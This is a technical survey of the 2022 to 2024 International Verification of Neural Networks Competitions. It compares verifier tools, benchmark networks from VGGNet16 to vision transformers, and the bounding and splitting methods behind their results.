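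*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) reports on eleven teams and twelve scored benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again with 1,274.9 points, ahead of MN-BaB, a new tool from ETH Zurich, with 1,017.5 and VeriNet with 892.4. The maximum was 1,300 rather than 1,200 because the two halves of one benchmark, SRI ResNet A and B, had separate scores. All three tools ran on GPUs and combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound. They found almost the same number of counterexamples (227, 227 and 228) but differed in their UNSAT answers, of which α,β-CROWN gave 723, MN-BaB 585 and VeriNet 526.

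The organisers also automated the evaluation. In 2021 they had installed each tool themselves, often debugging it with its developers. In 2022 a team entered the location of its code on a website, which started a cloud machine, installed the tool, ran it on the chosen benchmarks and showed the output live. Teams could test their tools as often as they liked on the machines used for the final run. According to Brix and colleagues, the automation allowed the competition to take on more benchmarks. Companies could propose benchmarks without entering a tool, as long as a participating team endorsed the proposal.

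### Three editions side by side

Brix and colleagues compare the scope of the first three editions as follows.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools registered | not available | 15 | 18 |
| Tools submitted | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| Benchmarks | 5 | 8, plus 1 unscored | 12, plus 1 unscored |
| Greatest network depth | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| Most parameters | 855,600 | 42,059,431 (sparse) | 138,356,520 |
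| Activation functions and pooling | ReLU, tanh, sigmoid | ReLU, sigmoid, max pooling, average pooling | ReLU, sigmoid, max pooling |
| Layer types | fully connected, convolutional | the same, plus residual | the same, plus batch normalisation |
| Applications | image recognition, control | the same, plus database indexing | the same, plus cardinality estimation |
| Benchmarks per tool, mean (range) | 3.0 (2–5) | 5.5 (1–9) | 7.3 (1–13) |

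The 2021 ranking has twelve places, though other counts give thirteen. Benchmark counts for 2022 also differ, because that year's report describes two unscored benchmarks, ACAS Xu and CIFAR2020.

VGGNet16, the largest network in 2022, has 138 million parameters, roughly three times as many as the largest 2021 network, from NN4Sys. That ratio understates the change because most of the NN4Sys network's 42 million parameters are zeros used as padding. The largest 2021 network without such padding, in CIFAR2020, has about 2.4 million parameters, and VGGNet16 has nearly 60 times as many.

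Only 11 of the 18 registered tools were eventually submitted. Brix and colleagues suspect that many teams could not manage the work of supporting so many kinds of network, since a tool scores nothing on a benchmark it cannot read. FastBATLLNN, an extreme case from the University of California, Irvine, handles only two-level lattice networks. Its algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed. It solved all 32 instances of TLL Verify Bench in less than a quarter of a second each. α,β-CROWN also solved them all but took up to 25 seconds per instance, and VeriNet took up to almost ten minutes. FastBATLLNN scored 100.0 on that benchmark and nothing on the others, and it came ninth overall.

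### The networks and what the top three tools solved

Müller and colleagues list the number of neurons for every benchmark but the number of parameters for only some. In the table below, the parameter counts for MNIST FC are calculated from the layer sizes, the OVAL21 count is from 2021, and a dash means no count is available.

| Benchmark | Architecture | Parameters | Neurons | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN / MN-BaB / VeriNet |
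|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional, max pooling | 138 million | 13.6 million | 1 to over 95,000 | 15 / 6 / 6 |
| Large ResNets (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet) | Residual | 5.4–31.6 million | 55,000–287,000 | 3,072 or 12,288 | 69 / 63 / 51 |
| Carvana U-Net | Image segmentation | – | 275,000–373,000 | 4,371 | 39 / 19 / 3 |
| NN4Sys | Database index, cardinality estimation | – | 384–94,000 | 1–4 | 152 / 106 / 57 |
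| CIFAR Bias Field | Convolutional | 363,000 | 45,000 | 16 | 70 / 37 / 70 |
| Collins RUL CNN | Convolutional | – | 5,500–28,000 | 2–200 | 60 / 60 / 59 |
| SRI ResNet A | Residual | – | 11,000 | 3,072 | 32 / 30 / 24 |
| SRI ResNet B | Residual | – | 11,000 | 3,072 | 39 / 38 / 31 |
| OVAL21 | Convolutional | up to 210,000 | 3,172–6,756 | 3,072 | 26 / 20 / 18 |
| MNIST FC | Fully connected | 270,000–530,000 | 512–1,536 | 784 | 84 / 71 / 71 |
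| TLL Verify Bench | Two-level lattice | – | 252–16,000 | 2 | 32 / 32 / 32 |
| RL Benchmarks | Fully connected controllers | – | up to 512 | 4–8 | 296 / 296 / 296 |
| Reach Prob Density | Fully connected | 4,600–70,000 | up to 512 | 3–14 | 36 / 34 / 36 |

The four new NN4Sys networks estimate cardinality, the number of records a database query will return. Their properties limit the error and require monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must produce a larger estimate.

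CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI, came fifth. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and computes no bounds. It answers UNSAT when the search fails, without a proof, so its counts are not directly comparable with those of the verifiers. On the Large ResNets, it answered UNSAT on all 98 instances. Other tools found counterexamples for three of them, so CGDTest lost 300 points. It received credit for the other 95 and placed second on the benchmark, ahead of MN-BaB and VeriNet. Up to 26 of those 95 answers had no proof from any verifier.

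### VGGNet16, instance by instance

VGGNet16 is a standard image classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its input is an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. The network has 13 convolutional layers, interspersed with max pooling, followed by three fully connected layers. Stanley Bak, the developer of nnenum, proposed the benchmark to scale up the networks that verifiers analyse.

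About 124 million of the 138 million parameters belong to the three fully connected layers, which contain only 8,192 of the 13.6 million ReLUs. Nearly half of the ReLUs are in the first two convolutional layers, which have fewer than 40,000 parameters between them. The parameter count therefore mostly reflects layers that contribute very few neurons for a verifier to bound or split.

For each property, Bak took one image and chose at random which pixels could change. The properties allowed changes to anywhere from a single pixel to more than 95,000 input values, about 63% of the total. Properties covering all 150,528 values appeared only in later editions, because in 2022 they caused a problem in the program that read the specification files.

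The results for the 18 instances follow, in order of α,β-CROWN's time. Times are in seconds and exclude start-up time. A dash means the tool did not solve the instance.

| Instance | Answer | α,β-CROWN | nnenum | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | SAT | 7.20 | 29.4 | 8.65 | 17.3 |
| 3 | UNSAT | 7.73 | 30.4 | 3.51 | 13.5 |
| 6 | UNSAT | 7.76 | 32.6 | 5.45 | 16.3 |
| 1 | UNSAT | 7.78 | 27.6 | 1.77 | 62.1 |
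| 0 | UNSAT | 7.79 | 31.0 | 1.70 | 11.0 |
| 2 | UNSAT | 7.83 | 45.9 | 353 | 742 |
| 10 | UNSAT | 7.87 | 61.8 | – | – |
| 5 | UNSAT | 14.3 | 197 | – | – |
| 12 | UNSAT | 18.5 | 145 | – | – |
| 9 | UNSAT | 18.9 | 171 | – | – |
| 11 | UNSAT | 54.2 | 936 | – | – |
| 4 | UNSAT | 72.1 | 983 | – | – |
| 8 | UNSAT | 164 | – | – | – |
| 14 | UNSAT | 857 | – | – | – |
| 13 | UNSAT | 1,003 | – | – | – |
| 15 | SAT | – | – | – | – |
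| 16 | undecided | – | – | – | – |
| 17 | undecided | – | – | – | – |

Only CGDTest found the counterexample for instance 15, which took it 642 seconds. It also found one for instance 7, but it lost points on four other instances for reporting counterexamples it could not support. Together, the tools solved 16 of the 18 instances, and by 2025 a single tool could solve the whole benchmark.

α,β-CROWN's time varies by a factor of about 140 on one and the same network. The first seven times, all between 7 and 8 seconds, probably consist mostly of loading the network, so the work of verification varies even more. nnenum uses a very different method and ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, yet it ranks the instances almost identically. MN-BaB and VeriNet solved exactly the six that α,β-CROWN finished fastest. Such close agreement between different methods suggests that the differences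 come from the properties themselves.

The number of free pixels is the most likely cause, but the published results are not enough to confirm it. Müller and colleagues do not list the number for each instance, and nothing indicates that the instances are numbered in order of pixel count. The image and the positions of the free pixels also change from one property to the next. It is therefore unknown whether any of the 14 proofs covers 95,000 free inputs, or how many free inputs the two undecided instances have.

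### Why a few free pixels make the network tractable

Each convolutional neuron in VGGNet16 receives values from a 3 × 3 patch of positions in the previous layer. If only one pixel can change, it affects 3 × 3 positions in the first layer. With 64 neurons at each position, that is 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the rest keep the values they have for the original image. The affected area widens to 5 × 5 positions in the second layer and keeps growing until it can cover 13 × 13 of the 14 × 14 positions in the last convolutional layer. Across all layers, the pixel can affect at most about 420,000 ReLUs, or 3% of the total. The verifier can run the network once to get the values of the other 97% and treat them as constants.

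Many of the affected neurons will also be stable. A neuron in the first layer adds up 27 inputs (3 × 3 positions in three colours), each multiplied by a weight. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, each free input can change by up to 0.01, and the sum is 0.01 for the original image. If one input is free, the sum can change by at most 0.001, so it stays positive and the neuron is stable. If all 27 are free, the sum can change by up to 0.027, so it can cross zero and the neuron is unstable. When 63% of an image's values are free and their positions are random, nearly every patch contains several free values. Almost no neuron is then constant, and the wider ranges make fewer neurons stable.

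Having few free inputs also saves memory. nnenum's star sets have a centre and one direction for each free input, each the shape of a full image. If one pixel's three colour values are free, the tool has to carry four images through the first layer, which is about as much work as classifying four photographs. With 95,000 free inputs, it would have to carry 95,001 images. Stored in full as 32-bit numbers, each would take up about 13 MB after the first layer, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes. The competition machines had at most 384 GB of memory, and their GPUs had 16 or 24 GB. Brix and colleagues list large networks with dense input specifications among the remaining challenges, and say they need particularly memory-efficient implementations.

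nnenum could not have read VGGNet16 without a further step, because it splits ReLUs and has no rule for max pooling, which keeps the largest of four neighbouring values. It used code from DNNV, a separate toolkit, to rewrite these layers. The maximum of two numbers p and q equals q + ReLU(p − q), so three ReLUs can replace each pooling operation. This made the network larger, but it gave nnenum second place on the benchmark.

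CIFAR Bias Field reduces the effective input dimension to 16 while still allowing every pixel to change. The VeriNet team, which proposed the benchmark, placed an extra layer in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier to convert 16 numbers into a bias field, a smooth distortion of brightness across the image. The network has 45,000 neurons, and α,β-CROWN and VeriNet each solved 70 of the 72 instances. MN-BaB solved only 37, so having few inputs does not make an instance easy for every tool.

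### The U-Net

The Carvana U-Net benchmark, from the carmaker Chongqing Changan, was the competition's first on image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel instead of the whole image. Here the network separates a car from the background. Its input is a 31 × 47 pixel image with three colour channels and a fourth channel that holds a mask, a set of pixel labels that the model has already produced. The network compares its new labels with the mask and outputs the number of pixels on which they agree, so a verifier can check one number instead of 1,457 separate labels. It must determine whether that number stays above 1,314, about 90% of the pixels, when every colour value may change by up to 1/255 or 3/255.

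The network has two versions. One has four convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. The other adds an average-pooling layer, which shrinks the image, and a transposed convolution, which enlarges it again. Both are simpler than a full U-Net.

Of the 72 instances, α,β-CROWN proved 39, MN-BaB 19 and VeriNet 3, and no other tool solved any. α,β-CROWN solved every instance that the other two did, and was always the fastest. On one instance that all three solved, α,β-CROWN took 2.3 seconds, MN-BaB took 28 and VeriNet took 264, with a time limit of 300 seconds. No tool found a counterexample for any of the remaining 33 instances.

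### Residual networks: training mattered more than size

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the Large ResNets benchmark to test scalability. It contains four networks for CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 images in 100 classes) and one for TinyImageNet (64 × 64 images in 200 classes). Each network has convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. Most of the convolutional layers are in residual blocks, of which the smallest network has four and the others have eight or nine. Every input may change by 1/255.

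Before the competition, the team measured the number of test images that survived a PGD attack and the number that plain CROWN, without optimised slopes or splitting, could prove robust. The last column below is the second number divided by the first.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Parameters | ReLUs | Survived PGD | Proved by plain CROWN | Share of survivors proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
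| CIFAR-100 small | 9 | 5.4 million | 55,460 | 37.92% | 20.14% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100 medium | 17 | 10.1 million | 55,460 | 40.42% | 29.08% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 large | 19 | 15.2 million | 286,820 | 39.31% | 29.89% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 super | 19 | 31.6 million | 68,836 | 38.83% | 27.53% | 71% |
| TinyImageNet medium | 17 | 14.4 million | 172,296 | 21.85% | 13.51% | 62% |

Among the CIFAR-100 networks, plain CROWN did worst on the smallest and best on the one with the most ReLUs. Training probably explains part of this. The team trained all five networks with a mixture of adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly after an attack has altered them, and certified training, which directly optimizes it for tight provable bounds. Certified training had a weight of 95% for the small and medium CIFAR-100 networks and 99% for the other three. But the medium network was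 easier to verify than the small one, even though it was deeper and had the same training mixture and number of ReLUs.

The team mixed certified and adversarial training because, according to its description of the benchmark, networks from certified training alone had low accuracy and were too easy to verify, while those from adversarial training alone were impossible to verify. Even with the mixture, the CIFAR-100 networks classify only 52% to 55% of unaltered images correctly, and the TinyImageNet network only 35%.

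Before the competition, the team removed the images that PGD could break or plain CROWN could prove. Of the 98 instances in the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 69, MN-BaB 60 and VeriNet 48. MN-BaB and VeriNet, but not α,β-CROWN, also found counterexamples for the same three instances, which the team's attack, with 20 restarts, had missed.

The MN-BaB team proposed SRI ResNet A and B, which it trained adversarially without certified training, using a weaker attack for A and a stronger one for B. Both networks use the same CIFAR-10 architecture, with one convolutional layer, three residual blocks, two fully connected layers and about 11,000 neurons, a twenty-sixth of the number in the CIFAR-100 large network. The radius for each image was at most 0.0035, slightly below the 1/255 used for the Large ResNets.

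| Benchmark (72 instances each) | α,β-CROWN: UNSAT + SAT | MN-BaB | VeriNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI ResNet A, weaker attack in training | 20 + 12 | 18 + 12 | 12 + 12 |
| SRI ResNet B, stronger attack in training | 28 + 11 | 27 + 11 | 20 + 11 |

α,β-CROWN proved 28% of the instances on network A, against 70% on the much larger ResNets. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because the proposers selected instances and radii in different ways. The comparison between A and B is cleaner, as only the training differs. Each of the three tools proved at least eight more instances on B. Brix and colleagues likewise list small networks with weak regularisation among the problems that can still be intractable, because they require an extraordinarily precise analysis.

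### Constraints over several neurons, and cutting planes

The two leading tools of 2022 gained precision from a type of constraint that the 2021 winner had not used. Linear relaxation normally encloses each ReLU between lines without regard to the other neurons. In the two-neuron network of the first section, where a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and f = a + b, this gives the bound f ≤ 3. The relaxation reaches 3 at (1, 0), where it allows a and b to be 1.5 each, although both are 1 in the real network.

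A **multi-neuron constraint**, which ERAN already used in 2021, describes what the neurons can do together. Write z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ for the inputs of the two neurons. Each can be anywhere between −2 and 2, but as x₁ and x₂ are between −1 and 1, they also satisfy

|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

The possible pairs therefore form a diamond inside the square given by the separate ranges. A ReLU's output never exceeds the absolute value of its input, so a + b ≤ 2.

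To use this constraint in bound propagation, a tool gives it a multiplier γ ≥ 0, much as β-CROWN does with the conditions from a split. The quantity 2 − a − b is never negative, so adding a multiple of it can only raise an upper bound:

f ≤ a + b + γ(2 − a − b) = (1 − γ)(a + b) + 2γ.

For γ between 0 and 1, the old relaxation still applies to a + b, which is at most 3. The result is

f ≤ 3(1 − γ) + 2γ = 3 − γ.

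With γ = 0, this is the old bound. With γ = 0.5, it is 2.5, which proves the property f ≤ 2.5, and with γ = 1, it is 2, the true maximum. The hand calculation in the first section needed three cases to prove the same property. In a deep network, a joint constraint is rarely enough to prove a property on its own, but it can still reduce the number of splits.

MN-BaB, from some of the same researchers as ERAN, uses these constraints within branch and bound. It computes the constraints for groups of neurons on the CPU and runs the bound propagation on the GPU. Its other modes include splitting the inputs and passing the whole problem to a MIP solver. Its developers chose the mode by hand for each benchmark or type of network.

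α,β-CROWN obtains its additional constraints from a solver. In a MIP, each unstable ReLU has a switch s that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. Solvers begin by letting the switches take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but too permissive. In the example, the false maximum of 3 corresponds to both switches standing at 0.75. A **cutting plane** is a linear inequality that holds for every solution with whole-number switches but excludes some of the fractional ones. The constraint a + b ≤ 2 is one, because it holds in all four combinations of on and off but excludes a = b = 1.5. General-purpose solvers produce such inequalities automatically, and they can link neurons in different layers.

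Running the solver to the end would take too long on most networks, so GCP-CROWN, the extension of CROWN that α,β-CROWN introduced in 2022, takes the solver's inequalities and leaves the rest of the search to branch and bound on the GPU. Each inequality has a multiplier like γ above, which the tool adjusts together with the α and β values. Any permitted values of these multipliers give a valid bound, as with α and β. An inequality that holds over the whole input region also holds in every branch, so the tool can reuse it throughout the search.

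It is hard to determine how much the cutting planes contributed to the 2022 result. The α,β-CROWN entry required CPLEX, IBM's MIP solver, for only one benchmark, OVAL21, whose proposers had chosen each radius to make the property difficult. It solved 26 of 30 instances there, compared with 14 of 30 the year before. MN-BaB solved 20, and VeriNet, whose description mentions neither kind of constraint, solved 18. These results are consistent with a large benefit from cutting planes, but the tools differ in many other ways and the 2022 rules required newly drawn instances. α,β-CROWN's lead on VGGNet16 cannot have come from CPLEX, and MN-BaB solved no more instances there than VeriNet.

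## 2023 and 2024: image generators, vision transformers and object detectors

The networks of 2022 consisted of ReLUs, max pooling, some sigmoids and layers that a verifier can treat as linear. In 2023 and 2024 proposers added networks that generate images, detect objects, compute sines and cosines, or weigh the parts of an image against each other. The largest network was still VGGNet16, but the networks became more varied, and a tool's score depended increasingly on which of them it could process at all.

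### Rankings and solved counts

Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, report on seven teams, ten scored benchmarks and four unscored ones. That year the organisers dropped the speed bonus and raised the penalty for a wrong answer to its present 150 points. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report on eight teams and twenty benchmarks, all scored. Twelve were in the regular track and eight in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams had voted for. The extended track had a maximum of 900 points because one of its benchmarks had two separately scored versions.

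| Tool | 2023 (of 1,000) | 2024 regular, first scoring (of 1,200) | 2024 regular, corrected | 2024 extended, corrected (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 1,200.0 | 1,200.0 | 900.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 0 | 1,113.1 | 70.9 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 1,000.8 | 1,000.8 | 398.5 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 751.0 | 751.0 | – |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 572.5 | 572.5 | 72.2 |
| NNV | 176.4 | 530.0 | 530.0 | – |
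| CORA | – | 251.7 | 439.5 | – |
| NeVer2 | – | 262.3 | 262.3 | – |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | – | – | – |

NeuralSAT rose from last place to second in 2024 after a scoring correction. The scoring program had counted 281 of its SAT answers as wrong because the tool wrote its counterexamples in a slightly different format from the expected one. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, lost points for the same reason. The format error cannot explain all of NeuralSAT's gain. The first scoring lists the tool on eight regular benchmarks, worth at most 800 points in total, so its corrected score of 1,113.1 must also include results on the other four.

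The 2023 counterexample format required tools to include the network's output, and several left it out or got it wrong. The organisers recomputed the outputs themselves rather than penalise the tools. A penalty would have moved PyRAT from third place to fifth.

Both reports conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs. That description fits α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT well, but Marabou and PyRAT, which placed second and third in 2023, both ran on machines without a GPU, and PyRAT did so again in 2024.

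The next table gives the most instances that any one tool solved, split into UNSAT and SAT answers. For the vision transformers, it leaves out 200 answers from Marabou that turned out to be unreliable. In all the other rows, α,β-CROWN had the highest count or tied for it, except on ACAS Xu in 2023, where only nnenum solved all 186 instances.

| Benchmark | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 of 186 (139 + 47) | 186 of 186 (139 + 47) |
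| CCTSDB YOLO | 39 (11 + 28), unscored | 39 of 39 (11 + 28) |
| cGAN | 21 of 21 (8 + 13) | 21 of 21 (8 + 13) |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 149 of 200 (117 + 32) |
| Collins Aerospace | 6 (0 + 6), unscored | 6 of 6 (0 + 6) |
| Collins RUL CNN | 62 of 62 (35 + 27) | 62 of 62 (30 + 32) |
| CORA | – | 158 of 180 (24 + 134) |
| Dist Shift | 72 of 72 (67 + 5) | 71 of 72 (63 + 8) |
| LinearizeNN | – | 60 of 60 (59 + 1) |
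| LSNC | – | 40 of 40 (40 + 0) |
| MetaRoom | 99 (94 + 5), unscored | 98 of 100 (91 + 7) |
| ml4acopf, 2023 version | 19 of 23 (18 + 1) | 22 of 23 (22 + 0) |
| ml4acopf, 2024 version | – | 62 of 69 (59 + 3) |
| NN4Sys | 194 of 194 (194 + 0) | 194 of 194 (194 + 0) |
| safeNLP | – | 1,080 of 1,080 (421 + 659) |
| TinyImageNet | – | 174 of 200 (131 + 43) |
| TLL Verify Bench | 32 of 32 (15 + 17) | 32 of 32 (15 + 17) |
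| Traffic Signs Recognition | 42 of 45 (0 + 42) | 45 of 45 (0 + 45) |
| VGGNet16 | 15 of 18 (15 + 0) | 18 of 18 (18 + 0) |
| ViT | 79 of 200 (79 + 0) | 84 of 200 (84 + 0) |
| YOLO | 63 (63 + 0), unscored | 60 of 72 (60 + 0) |

### Image generators

The cGAN benchmark, from Stony Brook University, is named after conditional generative adversarial networks, which are trained using a generator and a discriminator. Here the generator takes a distance and four noise values that control the surroundings, and produces a car camera's view of another vehicle at that distance. The discriminator takes the image and returns a real-or-fake score and an estimate of the distance. The proposers joined the two into one network that takes the five numbers and returns an estimated distance, generating a 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixel image as an intermediate step. The versions have between 500,000 and 68 million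 parameters. Some are convolutional and others contain a vision transformer.

Each property lets the five inputs vary within small ranges and requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance. A proof therefore shows that the generator and the discriminator agree, but not that the vehicle in the image appears at that distance, since both networks could be wrong in the same way.

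Six of the seven tools in 2023 could process at least some versions. Marabou found all 13 counterexamples but proved none of the other eight instances, in either year. nnenum, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT missed the same two counterexamples in 2023. NeuralSAT and NNV each proved three instances that year, with none in common. On one instance, PyRAT took 13 seconds, nnenum 54 and NeuralSAT 810. The published results do not list each instance's architecture, so it is unclear whether the transformer versions caused these differences.

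Dist Shift, from the Marabou team, has a similar design. A generator shears a handwritten digit, and a classifier then has to recognise the result. The report lists 792 inputs, but 784 of these are probably the pixels of the original digit, which each property holds fixed. That would leave only eight free to vary.

LinearizeNN (2024) places a generator in front of a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The network has 203,000 parameters and four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that control the generated camera image. Its proposers had approximated the controller with a set of linear models, and wanted to prove that the approximation is accurate. For a linear model Ax + b and an error range from L to U, the property is

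Ax + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U.

This property compares the output with a function of the input, a comparison that the VNN-LIB format could not express. The proposers therefore added a connection that carries the inputs around the network and a final linear layer that combines them with the output, so that the verifier only has to compare outputs with fixed numbers. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou solved all 60 instances. nnenum proved 59 but lost 150 points for its answer on the single SAT instance.

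### Power grids and a quadrotor

VNN-LIB also has no sines or cosines, so the ml4acopf networks contain them instead. AC optimal power flow is the problem of choosing generator outputs so that a grid meets demand within its physical limits. Because exact solutions take time to compute, researchers train networks to predict them. The benchmark, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, tests how badly a predicted solution can violate the limits when demand varies.

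The first part of each network makes the prediction with ordinary ReLU layers. The second part calculates any violation of the requirements that power flows balance at each point of the grid, that no line carries too much power, and that generators and voltages stay within range. This calculation uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs.

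Only α,β-CROWN solved any ml4acopf instances in 2023. Marabou also listed the benchmark but received no credit for any answers. In 2024 PyRAT entered too and solved 32 of the 69 instances in the new version, about half as many as α,β-CROWN.

LSNC, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed in 2024, builds even more of the problem into the network. It concerns the stability of a simulated quadrotor controlled by a small neural network. The file contains the controller, the equations of motion with their sines and cosines, and a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target state that must keep falling. The two models apparently have just 210 and 406 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 40 instances and PyRAT proved 15.

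### Transformers with two or three layers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, several attention heads update each patch with a weighted average over all the patches. A head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each patch. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the score of patch j for patch i is the product of a query and a key:

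sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ.

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1,

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₙ)),

and the head returns pᵢ₁v₁ + … + pᵢₙvₙ. Every q, k and v depends on the image, so a verifier has to bound products in which both factors vary.

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the ViT benchmark to encourage work on such networks, and reduced the models' size to make verification feasible.

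| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per 32 × 32 image | 4 | 16 |
| Radius in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images | 59.78% | 62.21% |

The models have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, so VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times as large. The team also replaced the layer normalisation usually used in transformers with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation calculated from the current input, which adds another nonlinear operation for verifiers to bound. Batch normalisation uses fixed values after training, so it is linear.

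Each of the 3,072 input values may change by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved 79 of the 200 instances in 2023 and 84 in 2024. The team had already removed images that were easy to prove or to attack, so these figures are a poor guide to how often such a model can be verified on an ordinary image. Still, the winning tool could fail to resolve an instance within 100 seconds on a transformer with three layers.

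In 2023 Marabou appeared to do far better, returning UNSAT on all 200 instances. It took 12 to 14 seconds on each instance of the first model and 54 to 62 seconds on each instance of the second, while α,β-CROWN's times varied widely. After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team traced Marabou's results to its use of the solver Gurobi. When Marabou's own bounds were inconclusive, it passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been a counterexample. No other tool's results contradicted Marabou's, because the proposers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample.

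The published 2023 ranking still includes these answers. Without them, Marabou would have had 494.1 points and fallen from second place to fourth, behind PyRAT and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN would have had 991.4, because its 79 proofs would have earned 100 points instead of 39.5.

### Bounding and splitting smooth functions

The bound propagation of earlier sections also works for curved functions, provided the tool can enclose each of them between linear ones. If a curve bends the same way over the whole range, a tangent and a chord will do. Between 0 and π/2, for example,

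2z/π ≤ sin z ≤ z.

Products take slightly more work. If q and k both equal a number t between −1 and 2, the attention score s = qk is t², which is never negative. The property to prove is s ≥ −0.25.

The verifier treats q and k as two separate numbers between −1 and 2. Neither (q + 1)(k + 1) nor (2 − q)(2 − k) can be negative, and multiplying them out gives two linear lower bounds:

qk ≥ −q − k − 1 and qk ≥ 2q + 2k − 4.

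With q = k = t, the right-hand sides are −2t − 1, which can be as low as −5, and 4t − 4, which can be as low as −8. Any weighted average of two valid bounds is valid as well. Two thirds of −2t − 1 plus one third of 4t − 4 gives

s ≥ −2,

because the terms in t cancel. No other weighting does better, so the verifier has to split the range of t and repeat the calculation on each piece.

| Where the range of t is split | Lower limit on the left piece | Lower limit on the right piece | Proves s ≥ −0.25? |
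|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| At 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Splitting at 0 finishes the proof, while splitting at the midpoint leaves the left piece unproven, so the verifier would have to split again. For a ReLU, 0 is the obvious place to split, because the function has a corner there and is linear on either side. A smooth function has no corner, and the best place to split it depends on both the function and the range.

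*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called GenBaB. It calculates good splitting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table. To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB uses the linear bounds it already has to estimate how much each split would help, because recomputing all the bounds for every candidate would be slow. α,β-CROWN used an early version in 2023, and its developers credited that version with the results on ml4acopf. It used an improved version in 2024.

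The example also shows why attention is difficult to verify. If the verifier treated s as a square, the tangent at t = 0 would give s ≥ 0 without any split. In a real attention head, q and k are different functions of thousands of pixels, so this shortcut is rarely available. The slack in each score then passes through an exponential, a division and another product before the next layer, which repeats the whole sequence.

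### Object detectors and binary networks

Three benchmarks involve YOLO, a family of networks that locate and label the objects in an image in a single pass. Some of their results are more informative about scale than others.

The properties in the benchmark named YOLO perturb an image of 52 × 52 pixels with three colour channels, or 8,112 values. α,β-CROWN proved 60 of the 72 instances in 2024, and PyRAT proved 43. No tool found a valid counterexample in 2023 or 2024, although NNV reported 41 violations in 2023. The size of the network is uncertain because the 2024 report does not describe the benchmark and lists a range of 22,000 to 37 million parameters, nearly the same as for the unrelated NN4Sys benchmark.

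CCTSDB YOLO has about 100,000 parameters, and only two of its inputs vary. α,β-CROWN solved all 39 instances, 11 of them by proof, while PyRAT found two counterexamples and no proofs. The Collins detector has 1.2 million inputs, but all six of its instances are SAT (see the first section), meaning they have counterexamples and cannot be proved. The only proofs for a detector whose whole image can change are therefore those for the 52 × 52 version.

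The Traffic Signs Recognition benchmark, from the West University of Timișoara, introduced binary networks, whose weights are almost all 1 or −1. They replace ReLU with the sign function, which returns only 1 or −1. This makes a network compact enough for small devices, but the function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so gradients can't guide an attack. The networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42 of the 45 instances in 2023 and for all 45 in 2024. PyRAT found eight in 2023 and four in 2024. Every instance is SAT, so the benchmark tests how well a tool can search a binary network for counterexamples, but not how well it can prove that none exist.

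### Sentences as boxes

safeNLP (2024) was the competition's first benchmark on language. It concerns two small classifiers that could act as filters for a chatbot. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other has to recognise medical queries. The proposers first generated variants of each sentence by changing characters or words, or by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it. A second model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into 30 numbers. The smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence is the set of permitted inputs, and the classifier must give the same answer everywhere in it.

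The verifiers check only the classifier, not either language model. The classifier has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of 30 × 128 + 128 + 128 × 2 + 2 = 4,226 parameters. Most points in a box do not correspond to any of the generated sentences, so a counterexample may not be something a user could type.

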